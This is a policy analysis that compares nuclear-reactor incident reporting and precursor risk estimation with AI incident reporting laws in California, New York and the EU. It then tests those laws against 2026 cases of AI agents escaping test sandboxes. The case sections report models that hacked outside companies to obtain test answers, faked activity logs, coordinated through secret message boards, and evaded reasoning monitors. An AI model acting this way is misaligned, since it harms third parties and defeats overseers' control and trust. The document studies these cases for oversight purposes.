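Most reactor reports are public. The NRC posts event notifications online on most working days, and NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) lists several from November 2025, when a lapse in federal funding had halted the agency's normal operations. Withdrawn reports stay online, so readers can see both what the NRC first heard and what turned out to be true. For example, NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 18, 2025* (2025) includes an October notice from Arkansas officials about a company using radioactive material, now marked as retracted.

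Licensee event reports are public too. According to the NRC's training manual, a group of technical experts at the agency's headquarters reviews them for weaknesses in design, operation or equipment. If the experts find a problem that other plants may share, the agency can send a notice to the whole industry.

The openness does not extend to security. The contractor that screens licensee event reports for the NRC's risk analysts does not review those about security, and the analysts do not evaluate them.

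AI incident reports are confidential from the start. Signatories of the European Code send theirs to the AI Office, which must handle them under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. The Code provides for developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on new models where this is needed to manage systemic risk, but it does not provide for publishing incident reports.

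The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Other AI developers are not on that list, so the engineers best able to check for the same fault may never hear of it unless the company concerned chooses to tell them.

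The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This argument is stronger for AI than for most reactor faults. A saboteur would gain little from a report that a bearing overheated at a plant in Nebraska, but a European root cause analysis of an AI incident has to include the inputs that led to it. If those inputs were a set of questions that defeated a model's safeguards, anyone could copy them from a published report.

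That argument does not justify withholding the entire report. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety frameworks they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. If the same rules applied to incident reports, a developer could remove the dangerous questions and still publish the fact that a software update had switched off a filter.

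California will instead release summaries. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, confirms the date and has a space for a link to each year's report. New York's office will publish annual reports on AI safety from 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

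Aggregating reports works poorly when there are few of them. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and California's computing threshold is ten times higher. If the state receives two reports in a year, almost any technical detail could identify the company. The office could protect companies by giving only the number of incidents and their legal category, but nobody could use that information to fix a safety problem.

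The officials who do see the reports also need to be able to interpret them. In July 2025 the same European experts praised the AI Office's early recruits but called for many more, and endorsed a proposal to enlarge its safety unit to 100 people. California's reports go to an agency whose main work is responding to emergencies. SB 53 requires that agency to review them, but does not specify what the review must cover or what should follow from it. The law also requires an annual study of whether to update several of its definitions, including "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident".

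### How the NRC estimates the danger of an event

Through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, the NRC uses its reports to estimate how close plants have come to a serious accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) credits the programme with pioneering the field. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces it to a committee that reviewed the agency's first large study of reactor risk and recommended in 1978 that the NRC apply the study's methods to real events as they occurred. The inquiry into Three Mile Island then called for a systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry.

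The programme looks for accident sequences, which are chains of failures that end with an overheated and damaged reactor core. A typical chain might begin when a storm cuts the plant's outside power. The emergency generators then fail to start, the remaining pumps stop, and the crew cannot restore power before the core overheats. In a real event, only some of these failures happen. According to the NRC (1999), analysts match the failures that occurred to the sequences in a risk model and calculate the chance that the remaining failures would have followed.

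The result is the conditional core damage probability, the estimated chance that a given event would have led to core damage. Suppose a storm has cut the power and one of two generators has failed. The core would be damaged only if the second generator also failed (say a chance of 2 in 100), a steam-driven cooling pump failed (5 in 100) and the crew did not restore power in time (1 in 10). Multiplying these chances gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A real model adds up many such sequences. It also has to allow for shared causes, because a flaw that stopped one generator may well stop the other.

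Many reports describe a fault in idle equipment, with no storm and no shutdown. For these, analysts calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted:

added probability = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × duration in years

At a hypothetical plant, the normal frequency of core damage is 1 in 100,000 per year, and a failed backup generator raises it to 5 in 100,000, an increase of 0.00004 per year. If the generator was out of action for 30 days, the added probability is 0.00004 × 30/365, or about 3.3 in a million. The NRC counts such a fault as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million, so this one qualifies. The same fault lasting nine days would add just under 1 in a million and would not count.

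The duration is the whole time the equipment could not have worked, including the time before anyone knew. If a generator fails its monthly test and the evidence shows it could not have run since the last test, analysts count the full month.

They also look for other faults in the same period. Suppose the second generator was out for maintenance on 5 of those 30 days, and that with both unavailable the core damage frequency rose to 1 in 1,000 per year. Those 5 days add about 13.6 in a million to the probability of core damage and the other 25 add 2.7, so a sixth of the period accounts for more than four-fifths of the added risk. If each generator had its own report, nobody would have seen this without comparing the dates.

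The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* names the levels of probability. The colours come from the agency's system for rating inspection findings, and the programme often adopts that system's results.

| Probability of core damage | Precursor category | Colour of inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
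| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

For events such as sudden shutdowns, the threshold can be higher than 1 in a million. It is then the chance of core damage from a standard event at the same plant, the permanent loss of either its normal supply of cooling water or its main means of getting rid of heat. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut the reactor down and cut the outside power to one set of safety equipment. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

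### From 165 reports to ten precursors

Few reports need the full calculation. Idaho National Laboratory first screens all the reports for the NRC against a written list that includes power losses, shutdowns with complications and failed safety systems. A reviewer can also keep an event not on the list if they judge from experience that it could have led to core damage. An NRC analyst then tries a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions, which is often enough to rule an event out.

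For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match what happened and considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found another way to cool the core. A second analyst checks the work, and the operator has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor. The final analyses are public, and an online dashboard lets anyone search the precursors by plant, year or type of failed equipment.

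In 2024 operators submitted 165 licensee event reports, and the first screening removed 141. Of the remaining 24, nine were precursors. The NRC counted a tenth precursor at Waterford, where a generator failed a 24-hour test. Inspectors identified that case, but the operator had not submitted a report on it, so an agency relying on reports alone would have missed it.

The programme is separate from enforcement, so it also includes faults the operator was not to blame for. After a generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC concluded that no lapse by the operator had caused it. The analysts still calculated an added probability of 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other, and counted both as precursors.

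From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period of its history. Two losses of outside power accounted for about 65 per cent of the combined risk. Counting events alone would have given each of these the same weight as a generator fault that barely crossed the threshold.

The NRC found no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors over the decade and concluded that its oversight remained effective. About seven events a year is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a moderate rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. The agency did point to generator failures as a warning sign, since they produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the worst three-year period on record.

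Davis-Besse is the most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list, which runs to July 2024. Its score is 6 in 1,000, about six times the estimate in the early briefing. The analysts combined the corroded reactor head with two other weaknesses, both in equipment the plant would have depended on if the head had burst. Debris could have clogged the drain from which emergency pumps draw water, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating that water.

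Significant precursors feed into an annual report to Congress on the most serious events involving radioactive material. In the report for fiscal year 2025, the NRC found that no event at a commercial nuclear power plant met the criteria.

Some gaps in these estimates come from the reporting rules. Plants usually don't report a single failure when a backup is working, so analysts may not learn that two such failures overlapped. They partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional staff. Most plant models also leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks by other means.

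### What an AI regulator would need to do the same

If the monitoring of an AI company's internal coding agents failed for ten days and nothing bad happened, a regulator could write down the same formula as for the generator but would have no figures to put in it. Nobody knows how often a catastrophe would occur in a year with the monitoring on, let alone with it off.

The NRC estimates the frequency of core damage from events that happen fairly often, such as power cuts and generators failing to start, because core damage itself is extremely rare. An AI regulator could try the same approach. It would need to know how often agents attempt seriously harmful actions, how many of those attempts each safeguard misses, and how often a missed attempt could lead to disaster.

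Some of these numbers can be estimated, because studies such as Zhang's already measure how often coding agents try to evade monitoring, and developers can test what their monitors miss. But there are no comparable data for the last step, from a missed attempt to mass casualties. Reactor analysts also have a single, well-defined end point, core damage, while an AI catastrophe could be a cyberattack, a weapon or a model that escapes control, each with its own sequence of events.

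Even good estimates of failure rates would soon be out of date, because a developer may replace its model several times a year and the new one may fail in different ways. A diesel generator, by contrast, behaves much the same from one decade to the next. Safeguards can also fail together. If one AI model monitors another and both had similar training, they may both classify the same harmful action as harmless. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then make the system seem much safer than it is. An intelligent attacker, or a model trying to avoid detection, makes joint failure more likely by looking for a weakness that all the safeguards share.

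A shared vocabulary would be the easiest thing to create. "Monitor" can mean either a tool that blocks actions or one that only reviews logs. A regulator could publish a list of standard safeguards, such as input filters, action blockers, log reviewers and controls on access to model weights, and require developers to name the one that failed and its version. Analysts could then count similar failures across companies, as the component codes let them do for reactors, though this would not produce any probabilities.

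Researchers have begun to adapt the reactor methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a procedure in which assessors list the hazards created by an AI system's abilities, trace the paths from each hazard to harm in society, and assign bands of likelihood and severity. The procedure could supply the missing accident sequences, but the likelihoods rest largely on the assessors' judgement. Incident reports with enough detail would be one way to test them.

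Work on a shared vocabulary for AI incidents has concentrated on describing harm. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including the kind of harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The European Commission (2025) says that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with this framework wherever possible. That should help officials compare incidents between countries, but it will not help them compare failed safeguards unless someone adds categories for those.

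Unlike the legal reports, some databases of AI incidents are public. The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, mostly from news stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds news stories automatically. But journalists usually learn about the harm and seldom about the control that failed inside the company. The number of entries also depends on press interest, so a rising total does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous.

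*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to identify seven aspects of a reporting system that a designer must decide. These include the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, and what happens after a report arrives. California's law is detailed on who sends reports and who may see them, but it requires little more than a review and an annual summary after a report arrives.

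### Learning from narratives without a probability

A regulator can learn from a good account of an incident without a risk model. The pump failure at Cooper was not a precursor, and the NRC rated its safety significance as very low. The faulty work instructions were still worth knowing about, because another plant might have copied the same omission into the instructions for a more important pump.

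Narratives also show which causes recur. The NRC reviewed the past decade's precursors that involved inspection findings with a significant effect on risk, and found that the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting known problems. It reached this conclusion by sorting causes into groups, which an AI regulator could do with a few dozen reports.

In the invented case of the coding agent that deleted its logs, a full narrative would show that the agent had permission to alter the records used to monitor it. Other developers could then check their own agents for the same permission, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They could do this only if the report explained the cause and reached them, and California's law does not guarantee either.

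Probabilities matter more as the number of reports grows, because staff must decide which ones to prioritize. The NRC handles well over a hundred a year. Under today's narrow triggers, an AI regulator may receive so few reports that its staff can study each one closely. If legislators broadened the triggers to include failed safeguards, staff would need a way to rank the reports, even a rough one such as the number of safeguards that remained.

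A narrative can also be misleading, because the company involved writes it. Staff at Davis-Besse had a reasonable explanation for every sign of the corrosion, and a report on any one of those signs would probably have repeated the staff's explanation. A regulator that receives only a developer's account of an incident needs the power to ask for the underlying logs.

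## The AI incidents of 2026 tested against the reporting rules

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had entered other organisations' computer systems. No known death or injury resulted from any of these cases, so they are hard tests for laws under which reporting depends mainly on harm.

Announcing an incident on a company website does not satisfy a legal duty to report it to an authority. California keeps incident reports confidential, so a developer may have filed one without the public knowing. New York's law is not yet in force, but its definition matches California's, so each verdict under California's law will also hold under New York's from 2027.

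### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had already contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

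METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in late August. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, about 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four types of incident require harm that did not occur here, so only the fourth, deception, could apply.

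Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the deception clause in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but no public evidence then showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exemption for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the whole evaluation as exempt, but the statute's wording, "designed to elicit this behavior", favours the narrower reading. Arnold and Llerena found "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest condition to meet, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

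The August findings largely settle the first point, because an agent that fakes its activity logs is deceiving the developer who relies on them. Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on the word "materially". Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had requested, and some records of their activity were false. That is good evidence that the developer could lose control of such models in a more dangerous setting, and on that view OpenAI owed California a report. But the statute gives no baseline for the risk, and a state official had publicly said that no report was due, so OpenAI could easily defend not filing one. No public record shows that OpenAI filed a report, or that the state reconsidered after the investigators published their findings.

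OpenAI reported the hack to the European AI Office, according to Euractiv, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Hennis (2026) raises the same doubt in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a closed test (MLex, 2026).

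Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act did require a report, and their view seems right. The exemption covers only models not yet "placed on the market", and GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, points out. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting. OpenAI has also signed the European Code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model.

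Whether the report was on time is harder to judge, because the Code's five-day deadline runs from when OpenAI learned that its models were involved. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators looked only at 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

The isolated test environment was the equivalent of a reactor barrier, and the models got through it. A nuclear plant operator that finds one of its principal barriers seriously degraded must call the NRC within eight hours, even if no radioactive material has escaped.

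### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, in August and disclosed it on 9 September.

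In all four cases Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An outside company had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

| Claude model | What happened | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
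| Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped when it realised that the target was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | No more severe than the other three, in Anthropic's preliminary view |

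California did not require a report on any of these incidents. Even if Anthropic lost control of its models, that would be reportable only if it resulted in death or "bodily injury", and neither occurred. The deception clause does not apply because it requires "deceptive techniques", and Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

Mythos 5 complicates that last finding a little. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence otherwise. When Anthropic later ran some of its newer monitors on the transcript, they missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to judge that no real harm was occurring. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. But Anthropic had only weak evidence that the written reasoning differed from the model's internal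 state. A model that reasons its way to a convenient conclusion may mislead a monitor without using any technique against its developer.

Whether the European rules required a report depends on the model. Anthropic has signed the Code, and its models' involvement led to breaches of other companies' systems, so the remaining question is whether those breaches were "serious". Copying a company's user data and deleting its records is serious in any ordinary sense, and so is running hostile code on 15 systems. Anthropic therefore probably had to report the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, provided it was selling those models in Europe. The early version of Opus 4.6 is covered if the Act applies throughout a model's development, as the Commission believes. The internal research model is the most likely to be exempt, since Anthropic describes it only as a model for internal use.

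The four harms in the Act itself are a weaker basis for a report. Taking user data may breach European data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But the database that Opus 4.7 reached held several hundred rows of live data, and under the Commission's draft guidance, the interference should be on a large scale.

A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If the Code's five-day deadline ran from 24 July, it ended on 29 July, a day before Anthropic published. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's message was a formal incident report or an informal warning. No report to California is publicly known.

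A reactor operator would clearly have had to report the open internet connection, even if no model had ever used it. The exemption for a single failure with a working backup would not have applied, because isolation from the internet was the only barrier apart from the models' own training. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the cyber safeguards it adds to released products, and nobody was watching the logs in real time. A planned news release would have required a separate notification.

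Anthropic's two published accounts also show why the NRC wants a second, written report. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, after experiments on the transcripts, it withdrew that explanation, blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. The second account came 47 days after the discovery, within the 60 days a reactor operator has to submit a written report. If California's law had applied, a report repeating the July explanation would have satisfied it, and Anthropic would not have had to send a correction.

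On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute publicly reported a fifth case involving Mythos 5, in which the model took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had deliberately been given internet access for this test. No barrier had been broken, and a reactor operator does not have to call the regulator about puzzling behaviour alone.

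### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, which involved no hacking. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

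In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) records that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

Neither the European nor the Californian definition covers these two events. The tip deceived the police, but SB 53 covers only deception "against the frontier developer". The European definition doesn't apply because neither event was a cybersecurity breach or is known to have led to one of the four harms. The reactor rules would probably have required reports of both, because a plant must tell the NRC when it notifies another government agency, as a Florida plant does about sea turtles.

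The White House responded as if a duty to report existed. After Anthropic contacted the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, the task force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this process "not optional". But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement did not say how the government would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be.

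The NRC's bulletins after Three Mile Island had the same weakness, which the agency fixed with a binding rule in 1980. The federal government has so far only partly fixed it for AI. The task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that treats an AI agent's breach of its operator's controls as an incident, even when it affects nobody outside the company.

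### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed its incident in the first week of August. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a model Meta was developing reached the internet and hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test. Google confirmed a similar case in September, which *The Indian Express* reported under the headline "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI".

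It is unclear when either company discovered its incident. There are no known injuries and no known reports to California or the AI Office. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover Meta's incident because of the words "bodily injury". The same words exclude Google's incident, unless its model deceived the company.

The two companies' duties in Europe differ, although the events look much alike. Google has signed the Code, so it probably had to report if that version of Gemini was on sale in Europe. Meta has not signed, and the Commission's guidelines cover a model's attack on another company less clearly than the Code does. Meta's model was still in development, so Meta can also argue that the model had not been "placed on the market". Meta probably did not have to report unless the hack caused one of the four harms.

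The NRC's rules do not allow for such a difference. The same triggers apply to all plants, and a contractor's mistake does not relieve the operator of its duty to report. Both cases would count as a seriously degraded barrier. An NRC analyst would also have noticed that badly configured outside test environments were behind both Meta's incident and Anthropic's. The agency sends notices to the whole industry about shared weaknesses of this kind.

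### OpenAI's research model and the September pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company describes the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.

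OpenAI had tightened its procedures a month before. Fortune (2026) reported that after an earlier two-week pause, the company introduced monitoring tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to stop the training run or test. These time limits are shorter than any deadline in the AI laws, but they lead to a pause rather than a report. It is unclear exactly when OpenAI detected the research model's access, and no harm to outsiders is known.

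On these facts, California did not require a report. Nobody suffered "bodily injury", and nothing public suggests that the model deceived OpenAI. In Europe, the duty to report again depends on whether the breach was "serious". A model that reaches the internet without breaking into anything or copying its own weights has probably not caused a serious breach, and OpenAI could also argue that a research model is exempt. No report to either authority is publicly known.

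OpenAI's conduct in two earlier cases suggests it would read the European duty narrowly. In May its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board, and other agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems case in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI did not report the German case either.

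Omitting the German case was more questionable. Mission Local, citing Reuters, says the agents hijacked the site. Taking over someone else's website is hard to distinguish from a cybersecurity breach. Whether it was a serious breach depends on how much control the agents gained and how long they kept it.

If the model's isolation mattered as much to safety as a reactor's containment does, a reactor operator would have had to report the September event as a seriously degraded barrier. The pause itself is a less reliable guide to whether an event should be reported. No licence forced OpenAI to stop, as a reactor operator's licence can, so a rule based on pauses would have depended on the company's own procedures and might have discouraged it from pausing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had paused access to another internal model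 in July after the model showed failures that the company's tests had missed. KQED adds that this model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### The GPT-6.2 Astra test result

In the last case, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. According to the findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Nothing escaped and nobody was harmed. OpenAI disclosed the findings to the public at release, but no incident report to an authority is publicly known.

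California's law exempts the result because it came from "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether the model could evade monitors and found that it could. The European rules cover an incident that "leads to" harm, and this result led to none. Under the Code, developers should cover such findings in the separate reports they send to the AI Office about new models.

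Those other channels work only if developers use them. In September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing earlier Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the accusation.

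Reactor rules treat test results differently. Operators use tests to find out whether a standby pump has failed, and a failure can be reportable even if nobody needed the pump. The NRC exempts only the expected side effects of a test, such as the planned start of a safety system. Under that approach, OpenAI could leave out the model's attempt to evade the monitor, which was part of the test, but it could not automatically leave out the monitor's failure.

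Whether the failure was reportable would depend on how much OpenAI relied on that monitor. If other safeguards would have caught the same behaviour, the failure would resemble the loss of one train of a safety system with another available, which plant operators need not report. If the company's case for releasing the model assumed that reasoning monitors would work, a drop in their detection rate could be a condition the safety analysis had not covered. No American authority has approved a safety analysis for GPT-6.2 Astra that could be used to check this.

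### How officials reacted

The incidents raised doubts about California's SB 53 soon after it took effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

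The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early September the European Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. In October it revealed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

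By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that these could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, so the investigations may not concern reporting. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

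In the United States, the strongest demand for information came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

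The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can demand records of an incident that no reporting law covers. But it is investigating possible harm to consumers, not what other developers could learn from a containment failure. It also has to know about an incident before it can demand records, and it knew about these because the companies, their victims or outside researchers had made them public.

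### The cases against the rules

The European column assumes the Commission's reading of the Act. It applies the Code only to companies that have signed it.

| Case | Publicly known notice to an authority | EU AI Act and Code | California; New York from 2027 | Nearest reactor trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models hack Hugging Face | Report to the AI Office; none known to California | Probably required: one model was "placed on the market" | Arguable: "materially" | Seriously degraded barrier: report |
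| Anthropic's four intrusions | Commission informed, form unknown; none known to California | Probably required for models sold in Europe: "serious" | Not required: "bodily injury"; "deceptive techniques" | Seriously degraded barrier: report |
| Anthropic's visa forms and police tip | White House task force, State Department and Philadelphia police | Not required: no listed harm or breach | Not required: "against the frontier developer" | Notice to another agency: report |
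| Meta's test model | None known | Probably not required: not "placed on the market" | Not required: "bodily injury" | Seriously degraded barrier: report |
| Google's Gemini | None known | Probably required if that version was "placed on the market" | Not required on known facts: "bodily injury" | Seriously degraded barrier: report |
| OpenAI's research model, September | None known | Probably not required: "serious" | Not required on known facts: "bodily injury" | Seriously degraded barrier: report if safety depended on isolation |
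| GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors in tests | None known; public system card | Not required as an incident: "leads to" | Not required: "designed to elicit this behavior" | Unanalysed condition: report if the safety case relied on the monitor |

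## Triggers for AI events that exceed no measured limit

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 fell outside California's law because they injured nobody. The reactor rules cover comparable events mostly by requiring operators to compare the plant with a document, such as its technical specifications or safety analysis, and report significant departures from it. An AI regulator could require the same of developers if they had documents precise enough for the comparison.

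### Proposals for reporting near misses

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that as of April no binding AI framework required reports of near misses, although aviation, industrial safety and banking all offered precedents. The Illinois law of July does not require them either.

Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Three kinds of event qualify immediately, regardless of how much harm has followed: a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. The idea comes from World Health Organization rules that require countries to report any case of smallpox. A later criterion covers near misses that reveal a failure other systems may share. The team tried the criteria on ten cases. In one, security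 researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had resulted, but the case still triggered an alert under the near-miss criterion. The test was small, and other assessors might have classified some of the cases differently.

Other researchers want a broader reporting duty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to require reports of near misses and of all incidents, however minor. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, are more cautious. They note that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary but could be mandatory, and that companies should not be punished for reporting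 in either case. They cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, which nobody has established, a law that requires reports only after serious harm would leave most of the available evidence unreported.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index published in November that compares countries, includes explicit coverage of near misses, hazardous situations or precursors among its criteria for national reporting systems.

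### Seven triggers and their baselines

The table adapts seven reactor triggers to AI. The last column shows how far any law or proposal already uses each one.

| AI event | Nearest reactor trigger | Baseline | Who sets the baseline now | Existing law or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the developer's safety framework | Operation the technical specifications prohibit | The published framework | The developer | California and New York require compliance but not a report |
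| Emergency halt of a training run or deployment | Required or sudden shutdown | A written halt procedure | The developer, if it has one | None in law |
| Loss of a safeguard that no other safeguard covered | Condition that could have prevented a safety function | A list of the safeguards that control each risk | The developer | New York's original RAISE Act, with evidence of increased risk |
| One cause disabling several safeguards | Single cause affecting independent trains | A record of what the safeguards have in common | Often nobody | None directly; Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a cause |
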